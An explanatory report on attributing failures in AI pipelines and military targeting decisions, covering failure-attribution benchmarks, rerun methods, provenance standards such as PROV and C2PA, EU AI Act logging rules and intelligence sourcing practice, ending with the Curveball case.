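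Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. So when one expert marked a step, there was about a 30% chance that both of the others had marked it too, and a 35% chance that neither had. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how to do the task. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code.

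In and colleagues conclude that language models had scored badly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks assumed a single cause. In their own test, they had each model give three answers per run, combined the answers into a ranking of suspect steps, and compared it with the experts' ranking. Every model beat random guessing. On the longer runs, the models scored between 0.29 and 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing scored 0.13.

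The experts' disagreement is good evidence that a single label can mark reasonable answers as wrong. It doesn't show that the models were better than they had seemed, because In and colleagues changed the question, the number of attempts and the scoring all at once, and a ranking score can't be compared with the share of exact matches. A direct test would count how often a model's single answer matched a step that any of the three experts had marked.

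Experts can agree more closely when the question is narrower. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports near-perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.929, where 1 is complete agreement) among people who sorted failures on a software benchmark into defined categories. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had to name one step, reached 0.64 on a similar measure before they discussed the difficult cases. An inquiry that asks several experts what went wrong should therefore settle on a definition first and publish any remaining disagreements.

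### What full records add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not all of its input. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing input makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures and records each agent's instructions, inputs and tool results, along with the design of the system.

| What the investigating model could use | Right agent | Right step |
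|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system details, but not inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs, but not system details | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

The full record raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues emphasise as a 76% relative improvement. Including the agents' inputs helped more than including system details. Without the inputs, an investigator can see that one agent produced output after another but cannot tell what the second agent received. The same problem arose with the analyst whose report might have depended on the classifier's flag.

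The ability to rerun the system raised accuracy by only three percentage points, or about seven of the 220 failures. This may understate its value, because Chen and colleagues scored every answer against the experts' labels. If a rerun showed that the experts had picked the wrong step, the correct answer would have counted as a mistake.

Early errors were especially hard to find in one of the three systems, a team of specialised agents under a central planner. Step accuracy was 52% for failures that began in the last third of a run, but only 8% for those that began in the first third. When an AI component supplies information at the start of a long process, its mistakes are the hardest to trace with this kind of analysis, because they may look harmless until much later.

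### Planted errors and natural ones

Expert labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, so some researchers insert the errors themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) describes 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. *ReCast* (2026) reports that *Who&When Pro* kept only the cases in which the inserted error turned success into failure. This gives each error label a causal basis that an expert's reading of a log doesn't have.

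Planted errors can be too easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a basic word-counting classifier that judged each step without comparing it with the others. In the two agent systems whose reasoning the benchmark records, it found the planted error in 95% and 100% of runs. On the second system, an agent that plays text games, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored only 56% to 59%.

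Part of the explanation is that the recorded reasoning in the text-game runs happened to stop right after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error, those models lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained models lost at most 9.

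A second benchmark in their audit mixes planted errors with failures that arose naturally:

| Method | Planted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees one turn at a time | 66% | 20% |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal activations | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% |

The trained classifiers did far worse on natural failures than on planted ones, whereas GPT-4.1 did slightly better. The type of task may explain some of this, because every coding failure was planted and most natural failures came from other work. Among tasks of one type, the classifiers' gaps shrank to about 10 points and could have been due to chance.

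Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast in *RecordRoute*. Their method found the right step in 91% of the planted failures in *Who&When Pro* but in only 27% of the natural failures in TraceElephant. The natural runs were also longer, with about 27 steps to choose from instead of 6. Even so, a vendor's claim that a tool finds 91% of errors would be a poor guide to how it would perform in a real investigation.

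### Attributions that a model does not state

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models that name the wrong step still contain information about the right one. They ran seven small open models on logs from Who&When and recorded their activations at each step. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) to pick out the faulty step.

On the short runs, the best of three ways of prompting each model found the right step 11% to 24% of the time, while the probes found it 37% to 48% of the time. On the long runs, prompting found it 4% to 18% of the time and the probes 18% to 29%. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

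A probe shows only that the information is present, so they also edited the models' activations, a technique they call grafting. They first found attention heads, small units of the attention mechanism, that tended to focus on the faulty step. They then found other heads that strongly affected the answer, and added a signal to them that favoured the step the first group had focused on. Step accuracy on the short runs rose to between 22% and 38%.

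The edit shows that this internal activity can change the answer, but it is less clear that the models had worked out which step was at fault. Zheng and colleagues used expert labels both to train the probes and to choose which heads to trust, so some of the probes' success may have come from the labels. In Xu and Gao's audit, a similar probe beat GPT-4.1 on planted errors but lost to it on natural failures, which suggests that probes can learn superficial patterns. The largest model Zheng and colleagues probed had 7 billion parameters, so the gap may also differ in the models that organisations use for important work.

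Still, the finding suggests that a model's records may contain more about a failure than the model's own explanation does. If an organisation has kept the model, investigators can examine its activations as well as the text it produced.

### Why reruns are imperfect

Reading a log produces only a hypothesis about what caused a failure. Several methods test the hypothesis by changing a step and running the system again. *DoVer* (2025) describes a method that identifies a suspected step, intervenes there and checks whether the result improves. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that keeps everything before a chosen step, replaces the step with a corrected version and reruns everything after it. The method counts the step as responsible if any of several attempted corrections turns the failure into a success.

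Random sampling makes that last rule risky. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same pipeline can fail once and succeed the next time. If it would succeed in 20% of reruns with nothing corrected, five attempts to correct a harmless step would produce at least one success 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and the step would wrongly appear to have caused the failure. Investigators can guard against this by also rerunning the unchanged pipeline many times and comparing the two success rates.

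Shah notes that commercial services can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups users' requests. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed reproduced its output exactly.

Shah's own method uses the randomness by returning to each step in turn, letting the agent choose again, running the pipeline to the end many times, and recording how often the failure recurs. Choosing again at an early step also changes every later choice, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new choice still makes a detectable difference. This step is a statistical version of the point at which failure became inevitable. In the school example, the method would select the checking agent, if that agent sometimes opens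 the images.

Rerunning a component that makes the same mistake every time will show no effect, however much its output mattered, which is a serious limitation. If an image classifier always mislabels a certain kind of roof, for example, the experimenter has to replace its output with a different one, which Shah's software also allows. When two errors cause a failure only in combination, the software can use Shapley values to divide responsibility between them. Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers.

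A replay can also differ from the original in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated environment at 24 points and restored them, using a fixed script in place of a language model. The environment's tools failed at random, but the snapshots omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. As a result, the restored runs departed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

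Five copies restored from the same snapshot still agreed with one another every time, so repeating the replay would have given an investigator false confidence in the result. Only a comparison with the original run revealed the error. Saving the missing position removed every discrepancy. The final result of the task never changed, because the script retried after a tool failed, and nobody has measured how much such differences would affect a real agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing rerun method that reported how closely an unedited replay matched the original.

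Correcting the log does not undo what an agent has already done. In one coding experiment, agents fixed 59% of bugs when they started each time from a correct version of the software, but 37% when they had to build on their own earlier work. If a mistaken output has already sent a drone to the wrong district, deleting that output from the log and rerunning the later steps measures only part of its effect. To measure the whole effect, the rerun has to start from the state before the drone moved.

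Reruns also become harder to interpret as time passes, because the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model and the databases it used may have changed. A rerun with a newer model shows what that model would have done, and it may be right where the old one was wrong. Investigators can check for this by first rerunning the pipeline with no edits and counting how often it reproduces the recorded actions. If it rarely does, the edited reruns are weak evidence about the original event. Investigators can replay old tool results if someone kept the logs.

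### The person at the end of the pipeline

An inquiry can't rerun the officer's decision to approve the strike, because by then the officer knows how the strike ended and what the AI got wrong, and can't judge the same file afresh. Other officers could judge it without knowing the outcome, but their answers would only show what officers of that kind tend to do, which doesn't establish what this one would have done.

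Reruns can still help estimate how much the classifier's flag mattered. Suppose the unchanged pipeline puts the school on the target list every time, but without the flag it does so in only 30 of 100 reruns. In the other 70, nobody would have asked the officer to approve the strike. If officers on a panel approve the strike 80% of the time when they see the files from those 30 reruns, the chance that it would have gone ahead without the flag is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. There is therefore about a 76% chance that the strike would not have gone ahead without the flag.

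The panel is the weakest part of that estimate, because its members are under no time pressure and no lives depend on their answers. Without the panel, the chance that the flag was decisive ranges from 70%, if the officer would have approved all 30 files, to 100%, if the officer would have approved none. This range is much narrower than the one the court trial left for a single bail decision, but it holds only if the school had no other way to reach the officer's desk, such as a colleague's phone call.

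## Provenance records and what they can show

To rule out other routes to the officer's desk, an investigator has to know where each item in the file came from and who handled it. If the software recorded that history at the time, nobody has to reconstruct it from memory. Several standards describe how to record it.

### The W3C model

The most general of these standards is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C published it as twelve documents on 30 April 2013. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, describes PROV as neutral between fields, so geneticists, journalists and governments can all extend it. W3C's *PROV-DM*, the document that defines the data model, distinguishes three kinds of thing:

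- An entity is a piece of data or an object, such as an image, a flag or a report.
- An activity uses or produces entities over a period of time, such as classifying an image.
- An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an entity or activity. It need not be an AI agent.

Named relations connect them. The table gives a simplified record, with invented times, for the version of the worked example in which the analyst saw the classifier's flag before writing.

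| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(classify, image, 09:02) | The classification run took in a satellite image |
| wasGeneratedBy(flag, classify, 09:02) | The run produced the flag |
| wasAssociatedWith(classify, classifier-v3) | Version 3 of the classifier did the run |
| used(write, flag, 09:10) | The analyst opened the flag while working on the report |
| wasGeneratedBy(report, write, 09:31) | The analyst finished the report |
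| wasAssociatedWith(write, analyst) | The analyst was the author |
| used(decide, flag, 09:34) | The commander opened the flag |
| used(decide, report, 09:35) | The commander opened the report |
| used(decide, intercept, 09:36) | The commander opened the intercept |
| used(decide, assessment, 09:37) | The commander opened the language model's assessment |
| wasGeneratedBy(approval, decide, 09:40) | The decision produced an approval |
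| wasAssociatedWith(decide, commander) | The commander made the decision |

A list of what the commander saw would omit the 09:10 entry. That entry shows that the flag may have reached the commander twice, directly and through the analyst's report, so whether the flag was decisive depends on whether the analyst would have written the report without it.

The record can't settle that question. Under PROV's rules, the fact that one activity used the flag and produced the report doesn't establish that the report derived from the flag. Someone has to state the derivation separately, as wasDerivedFrom(report, flag), and in this case only the analyst is in a position to do so.

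PROV's wasInfluencedBy relation is a general one that covers more specific relations, including "used". W3C defines influence as a capacity to have an effect. A correct PROV record could therefore list the flag as an influence on the decision even if the commander ignored it.

### Following a bad decision backwards and forwards

PROV has no built-in categories for a language model's prompts and responses, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent and each use of one of the agent's tools as an activity. If the tool calls a model, the record links the tool use to that call, the exact prompt, the response, and details of the model such as its name, provider and temperature setting. The agent's decision is an ordinary PROV entity, so later steps can link to it.

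One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which builds a part layer by layer. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect later layers, and another program scores the options. An AI agent sends the scores to GPT-4o, which chooses one of the options. The agent also considers its earlier decisions, so a mistake in one layer can affect the layers above it.

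Suppose the decision for layer 2 was faulty. The query to find the cause runs as follows:

1. It starts at the decision and goes back to the tool run that produced it.
2. From there it retrieves the prompt GPT-4o received and the response it gave.
3. It also retrieves the scores and predictions that the tool used, along with the decision for layer 1.
4. It follows the scores and predictions back through the scoring program and the physics model to the sensor data for layer 2.
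5. It then returns to the faulty decision and goes forward to the decision for layer 3, which used it, and so on to the last layer.

The query finds the places where the error could have entered, and the investigator then has to check what is stored at each one. The error began at the sensor if its reading was wrong, or with GPT-4o if the model chose a poor option despite correct readings and scores. Such a record also includes each step's inputs, which helped identify the faulty step in Chen and colleagues' tests.

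The forward half of the query is easier to misread, because it finds everything the faulty decision could have affected through recorded links, whether or not the decision changed it. Each decision uses the one before, so in a part with 1,000 layers, the query would mark all 998 layers after a fault at layer 2 as affected. But the agent might have chosen the same setting for layer 3 whatever it had done at layer 2. Only a rerun with the faulty decision corrected would show what it changed.

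Even so, a list of everything a source may have affected can be very useful. If an inquiry finds that one target came from an outdated database, a forward query could list every other target whose file drew on that database, and staff could check those targets before anyone attacks them.

Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the real one. They showed that the links can be used to answer such questions, but did not measure how often an investigator using them finds the true fault. Programmers also have to add a line of code to each tool they want to track, and a tool without that line could leave a gap in the record.

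### Recording why a model's output led to an action

In *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, a review published in September, Alnasir (2026) argues that a provenance record needs more than the order of events when a model chooses what happens next. Knowing that task B followed task A doesn't explain why the system chose B over C. At a minimum, he wants the record to identify the model's version, the input, the rule or threshold that turned the output into an action, and the resulting action. Depending on the case, it may also need the model's confidence, its settings and any preprocessing of the input.

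PROV-AGENT is designed mainly for agents built on large general-purpose models. An image classifier has no prompt and produces no written response that explains its output, but that output can still determine what happens next.

An ordinary log can miss, for example, how the threshold affected the result. Suppose the classifier scored the building 0.81 and the software flags anything above 0.80. A log that contains only the flag doesn't show that the case was close. If staff had lowered the threshold from 0.90 the week before, the building is in the file as much because of that change as because of the model, and investigators would want to know who made the change.

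Some systems retrain their models on new data while in use. A version number may then be too coarse to identify the model that produced an output, and the organisation needs a copy of the model as it was at that moment. Alnasir notes that software is often preserved by packaging it in a "container" with everything it needs to run, but that the container alone does not identify the model's weights, the training data or the choices made during a run.

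His case rests on reasoning about how such systems work. The review doesn't test whether people reach better conclusions when they have these extra fields, though it is hard to see how anyone could check a threshold that wasn't recorded.

### When an output leaves the organisation

A provenance database is of little use to someone who receives only a picture. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, has a standard called Content Credentials that attaches a file's history to the file itself.

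A camera that supports the standard writes statements, called assertions, about the device and the picture. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the image data, which no longer matches if someone alters the image. Software then digitally signs the whole package on behalf of a named signer. Editing programs that support the standard keep the existing history and add their own changes. According to C2PA (2025), there are lists of trusted signers and trusted timestamping services. The latest version, 2.3, extends the scheme to live video and plain text documents.

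A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has altered it since. The C2PA specification leaves open whether the provenance data is "good" or "bad". A signed, unaltered satellite image of a barracks would still pass these checks three years later, even if the building had since become a school.

The credentials are also easy to lose, because software can strip them from a file. NSA, ACSC, CCCS and NCSC-UK (2025), the cybersecurity authorities of the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain, recommend adding an invisible watermark and keeping a "fingerprint" of the content, so that someone can look up the missing credentials. In experiments they cite, this worked even for printed copies of images, but they describe text as particularly challenging. They also warn against treating a file as suspect just because it has no credentials, since the scheme is generally voluntary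 and people may have good reasons to withhold information.

Military and intelligence organisations attach a different sort of label. NATO's STANAG 4774 standard defines a confidentiality label, which gives an item's classification and any limits on who may see it. A companion standard, STANAG 4778, defines how to bind the label to the data, with a digital signature if required. US intelligence agencies have their own format for security markings and a Trusted Data Format that packages data with its labels.

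Classification labels exist mainly to control access. The "derived from" field in US markings gives the source of the classification, not of the claim. A report could pass through several systems with a correct label and no mention of the model that first identified a truck as a military vehicle. Separate rules cover how analysts cite their sources in the text.

Many developers track what AI agents do with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI represent a run as a tree of timed steps, with standard names for details such as the model and the tools it called. Saving the full prompts and responses is optional, since they can be long and sensitive, so a log may lack the text an investigator needs. Souza and colleagues found that when agent software does save prompts and responses, it typically keeps them apart from the records of the wider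 process. The log might then contain the agent's answer but no link to the target list that used it.

| Standard | What it records | Who signs | Where the chain tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV and PROV-AGENT | Links between data, steps and those responsible | Nobody, unless the organisation adds signatures | At any tool or person outside the tracked software |
| C2PA | A file's origin and edits | The device or program, on behalf of a named signer | Screenshots, stripped metadata, retyped text |
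| NATO and US labels | Classification, permitted recipients, origin of the item | The originator's system, where the binding is signed | When someone rewrites a report for release to others |
| OpenTelemetry | Timed steps, model calls, tool calls | Usually nobody | When a user pastes an answer into an email, or another company's system takes over |

A spoken briefing leaves a gap in all of these records. If the analyst tells the commander "it's a military vehicle", the last digital trace may be the analyst opening a file. PROV-DfA, an extension of PROV, can represent human actions such as the briefing, but somebody still has to record them. The phone call that would spoil the estimate from the reruns is also missing because nobody recorded it.

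### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many tools used in hiring, education and policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working, but for most systems the article does not list the fields they must contain.

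The exception is remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. For this, the log must include at least:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who checked the result.

This comes closer to what an inquiry would need because it names the human checkers, but it doesn't require a record of what they thought before they saw the match. The minimum also covers only inputs that produced a match. If the system wrongly failed to find someone, the log need not include the picture it searched with, which could leave an inquiry very little to examine.

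Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws can change that period. Six months is short, because an inquiry into a disputed decision may not have begun by then.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Most systems on the market by then can stay there without meeting the requirements, as long as their design does not change significantly.

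The commander's classifier would be outside the Act. Article 2 excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If a company sells the same platform to armies and police forces, the platform falls under the Act, but an army's use of it does not. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog, points to the difficulty of separating national security from public security, which is not excluded.

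Where the Act does apply, Article 86 lets someone seriously affected by a decision based on the output of most Annex III systems ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. That explanation depends on more than logs, because an employer could keep every log that Article 12 requires and still be unable to tell a rejected candidate whether the system's score made any difference.

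### Why an opened file is not proof of influence

Two commanders could both leave the record in the table above. Each opens the four outputs at the same times and approves the strike at 09:40. Each also multiplies the likelihood ratios and acts at 80%.

The only difference is that the second commander distrusts the intercept and gives it no weight. Before they open the language model's assessment, the first commander's estimate is 88.9%, which is already enough to act on, and the second's is 72.7%, which is too low. The assessment then raises the estimates to 97.6% and 93.0%.

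| | Before the assessment | After the assessment | Did it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commander | 88.9%: would act | 97.6%: acts | No |
| Second commander | 72.7%: would not act | 93.0%: acts | Yes |

The assessment made no difference to the first decision and was decisive in the second, but the two records are identical. A third commander might have made up their mind on the phone at 09:20 and clicked through the file as a formality, and that record would look the same. More precise timestamps or stronger signatures wouldn't help, because the three cases differ in what each commander believed at 09:37.

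A missing "opened" entry doesn't prove that an output had no influence, either. A colleague may have read the assessment aloud, or the software may have used it to colour a symbol on the commander's map. Access records can rule out influence much more reliably when they cover every route. An assessment that did not exist until 09:45 can't have affected an approval given at 09:40.

### Fields that would narrow the gap

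The most useful addition would be the decision-maker's own judgement, saved before the AI's output appears. In the example, the first commander would have entered "strike, 89%" and the second "hold, 73%", so the record would show how they differed. The entry should also include how sure the commander needed to be, since the but-for test needs a threshold. A certified time would stop anyone from changing the entry after the outcome is known, whether deliberately or because they misremember.

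An early judgement has the same drawbacks as experiments that ask people to judge twice. It also misses any influence that has reached the other sources. If the analyst's report grew out of the classifier's flag, the commander's own judgement after reading the report already reflects the flag. To detect that influence, the analyst would also have to record a view before opening the flag.

The time each item spent on screen is easy to record, but it only sets an upper limit on how much the commander read. Four seconds is too short to read a 900-word assessment, so a viewing that brief is good evidence that the commander didn't read it all. A long viewing could mean careful study, or a screen left open during a conversation.

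The record should also include the other options shown, with their order, scores and any citations, ideally as a copy of the screen. It should link to the items that a filter removed. Without these, an investigator can't tell whether the commander chose one building from a list of fifty or saw only one. The software should log the time it produced an output separately from the time it displayed it. If a fault sometimes prevents the display, decisions made in those cases may serve as a rough comparison for decisions made with the AI's output.

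The only practical way to record calls and conversations may be a free-text box for anything else the commander took into account. People will leave things out, but an entry made within minutes is likely to be better than an interview a year later.

At the pace claimed for the first day of the war with Iran, 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a 30-second entry for each target would add more than eight hours of work across the staff. Asking for an early judgement in only a random tenth of cases would cut that to about 50 minutes and still be enough to estimate how often the AI's output changes decisions. But if a strike went wrong, there would be a nine-in-ten chance that nobody had recorded an early judgement for it.

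## How intelligence agencies cite and grade their sources

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to show which sources a judgement depends on. Analysts therefore already write down part of what is needed to trace how much one AI component's output shaped a decision. The ODNI rules govern the reports that a commander reads, so they don't cover the commander's own decision.

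### What an analyst has to declare

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2015 directive known as ICD 206, requires a numbered endnote for each source that the text names or that a specific part of the analysis depends on. The endnote gives the originator, the date and an identifier for retrieving the source. It should point to the most original usable source, so an analyst who learned of an intercept from a colleague's summary should cite the intercept.

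Background material that doesn't "expressly affect or support" the analysis goes in a separate, optional list, which analysts may not use just to show how widely they searched. A source therefore need not appear anywhere if the analyst read and dismissed it, or if it influenced them without their noticing. An analyst who glanced at the classifier's flag and then studied the images might leave the flag out in good faith.

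ICD 206 also calls for two kinds of description. A source descriptor covers the quality of one source, such as its access to the facts, its possible bias and the age of its information. A source summary statement should cover the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, which of them corroborate or contradict one another, and which are most important to the key judgements. ICD 206 and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, both "strongly encourage" the summary statement but do not require it.

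That last item is the closest everyday practice comes to declaring a source's share of influence. In the worked example, it might read: "This judgement rests mainly on an image classifier's detection, supported by an analyst's report and an intercept." That sentence would be useful to an inquiry, especially since the analyst wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. But "most important" could mean that the classifier supplied the strongest evidence, or that the judgement would have changed without it. The classifier supplies the strongest evidence with either three or four sources, but removing it changes the judgement only when there are three.

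The analyst could remove the ambiguity by adding one sentence: "Without the classifier's flag, we would say 'likely' instead of 'very likely'." The estimate is 88.9% with all three sources and 57.1% without the flag, and ICD 203 defines "very likely" as 80–95% and "likely" as 55–80%. The directive already asks analysts to explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong, so doing the same for an important source would be a small addition.

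ICD 206 has gaps that matter for military decisions. Each agency nominates the types of report that the directive covers, and the directive concerns reports that leave the agency, so a target list that a military staff draws up for itself may fall outside it. In a crisis or a time-sensitive operation, an agency may send out a report without its sources if it reissues the full version within 30 days, but the commander may have acted on the first version by then. Agencies must keep a record of short-lived sources, such as a phone conversation or a chat transcript, for at least a year, twice the EU AI Act's minimum for logs.

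### Grading the source and the information separately

ICD 206 calls for descriptions of sources in words. NATO forces use a two-part grade, often called the Admiralty code. A letter grades the source's reliability, and a number grades the credibility of each piece of information.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
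| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Agencies grade a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information because a usually reliable source can pass on an improbable rumour (B5), and an unreliable source can report something that others confirm (E1).

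The letter grade suits a human informant better than a classifier, because the same classifier's flag can be strong evidence in one region and weak evidence in another where the classifier flags more civilian buildings. A single letter can't fit both cases.

A grade of 1 is justified only if the confirming sources are independent, and the person assigning the number may not know whether they are. If the analyst's report grew out of the classifier's flag, a staff officer who sees both might upgrade the flag from 3 to 1 because the report seems to confirm it. This is circular reporting, in which one original item arrives through several channels and people mistake it for independent confirmation.

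Research on how people use the grades is old and not encouraging. *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) examined reports from a US Army exercise and found that most carried matching grades, such as B2 or C3. The graders may have formed one overall impression and recorded it twice. *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) found that Army officers differed widely in the probabilities they attached to the same grade, and that the number influenced them more than the letter. An investigator therefore can't tell from the grade alone how much weight a commander gave the source.

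### What analysts must disclose about AI

The most detailed public rules on citing AI are in ICS 206-01, a standard ODNI issued on 2 December 2024. It applies ICD 206 to public and commercial information, including news reports, social media and commercial satellite images. Federal News Network reports that it replaced a 2017 version that was not public, and Pangea Research says the old version didn't mention AI.

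According to Pangea Research, the new standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader must be able to judge. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists what the analyst should document: the tool's name and version, its measured performance, where its training data came from, and relevant settings. In *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen told GovCIO Media & Research that analysts should be able to cite an AI's inferences, judgements and scores, along with how the system determined them.

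For model-generated text, the prompt matters too. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's sample description, which names an invented chatbot platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. The prompt would help an investigator rerun the request, but the sample as Mason gives it doesn't identify the model behind the platform.

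A second rule covers data that arrives through a middleman. If a company collects social media posts and adds locations or sentiment scores, the citation should include who created the original data and what the company changed.

Applied to three common tasks, these rules lead to roughly the following disclosures.

| What the model did | What the analyst should disclose | What the reader may still not know |
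|---|---|---|
| Summarised a set of articles | The tool and the prompt, plus the original articles that the judgement depends on | What the summary left out |
| Translated an article | The original article and the translation tool, or the data provider that translated it | Whether another translation would have changed the judgement |
| Detected a vehicle in a commercial image | The image, the model and its version, its accuracy, and the threshold for a detection | Whether the analyst would have noticed the vehicle unaided |

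The rule to cite the most original source can hide a model's part in the work. Suppose a chatbot picks one article out of 5,000, and the analyst reads it, finds it convincing and cites it. The citation is correct, and checking the original is good practice. But the chatbot's selection determined which article the analyst read, and the report won't mention the chatbot if the analyst treats it as just a search tool. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) notes that the FBI uses AI to help evaluate and prioritise tips. If such a tool ranks a tip too low, an analyst may never see it or cite it.

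ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as ICD 505, is broader than the citation standard because it also covers AI used on secret material. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when data is "produced or substantially influenced" by the intelligence agencies' AI. They may withhold the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods. Agencies must also keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs "to the maximum extent practicable", and staff are responsible for analysis that draws on AI.

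ICD 505 is unusual in requiring disclosure based on AI's influence rather than its presence, but it doesn't define "substantially" or name a baseline. Under the but-for test, the same classifier flag would require a notice in the three-source example but not in the four-source one. The notice requirement doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. These rules may soon change, since Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that ODNI is working on a new policy framework and standards.

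The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, has gone furthest in labelling AI output. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* describes a border that the agency puts around AI-generated products, with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). A matrix shows which steps a machine carried out, such as interpreting the image or distributing the product. This is much more useful than a single "AI was used" stamp, because errors in different steps raise different questions. Software fills in the label, so analysts don't have to remember to do it. But the label only covers how the NGA made its own product. Once an analyst elsewhere uses that product in a new report, the reader depends on that analyst's citations to trace the machine's part in it.

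The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he expects them in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. A citation system built around sources is poorly suited to recording such help. If a model reads ten properly cited reports and proposes "very likely" where the analyst would have written "likely", every endnote will be accurate, but none will show that the wording came from the model.

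The best evidence of the AI component's contribution would be the prompts and successive drafts. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions.

### Curveball and the Iraq estimate

In the late 1990s, US intelligence agencies said only that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, their joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, a National Intelligence Estimate, concluded that Iraq had them. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in March 2005, found that reports of mobile production units had been instrumental in this change. For those reports, the estimate relied primarily on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later proved to be a fabricator.

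The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* traces how the claims of a source known as Curveball travelled. Germany's intelligence service controlled access to him and passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA never had access to him. The reports all relied on this one witness, so counting them would have overstated how many sources supported the claims.

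The WMD Commission criticised the daily intelligence briefings for senior officials for repeating the same claims until a few sources looked like many. The claims then reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* counts at least four pre-war speeches and statements in which President Bush cited the mobile factories. Secretary of State Colin Powell described them to the UN Security Council, and according to the National Security Archive, both major US investigations found that the CIA information behind his claim came principally from Curveball.

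The estimate had other support, so circular reporting does not fully explain the failure. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for the weapons after the invasion, lists an Iraqi civil engineer who reported production facilities on trailers, and another source who described units on trailers and rail cars. The DIA had concluded by May 2002 that one supporting source, a defector introduced by an Iraqi exile group, was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts kept using it. Searching forward from that report through provenance records would have found every assessment that relied on it.

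One anecdote does show circular confirmation. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* quotes an account of a meeting at which a CIA analyst defended Curveball because she had confirmed many of his details on the internet. The head of the CIA's Germany group replied that Curveball had got them there too, in which case her confirmation was not independent of his account.

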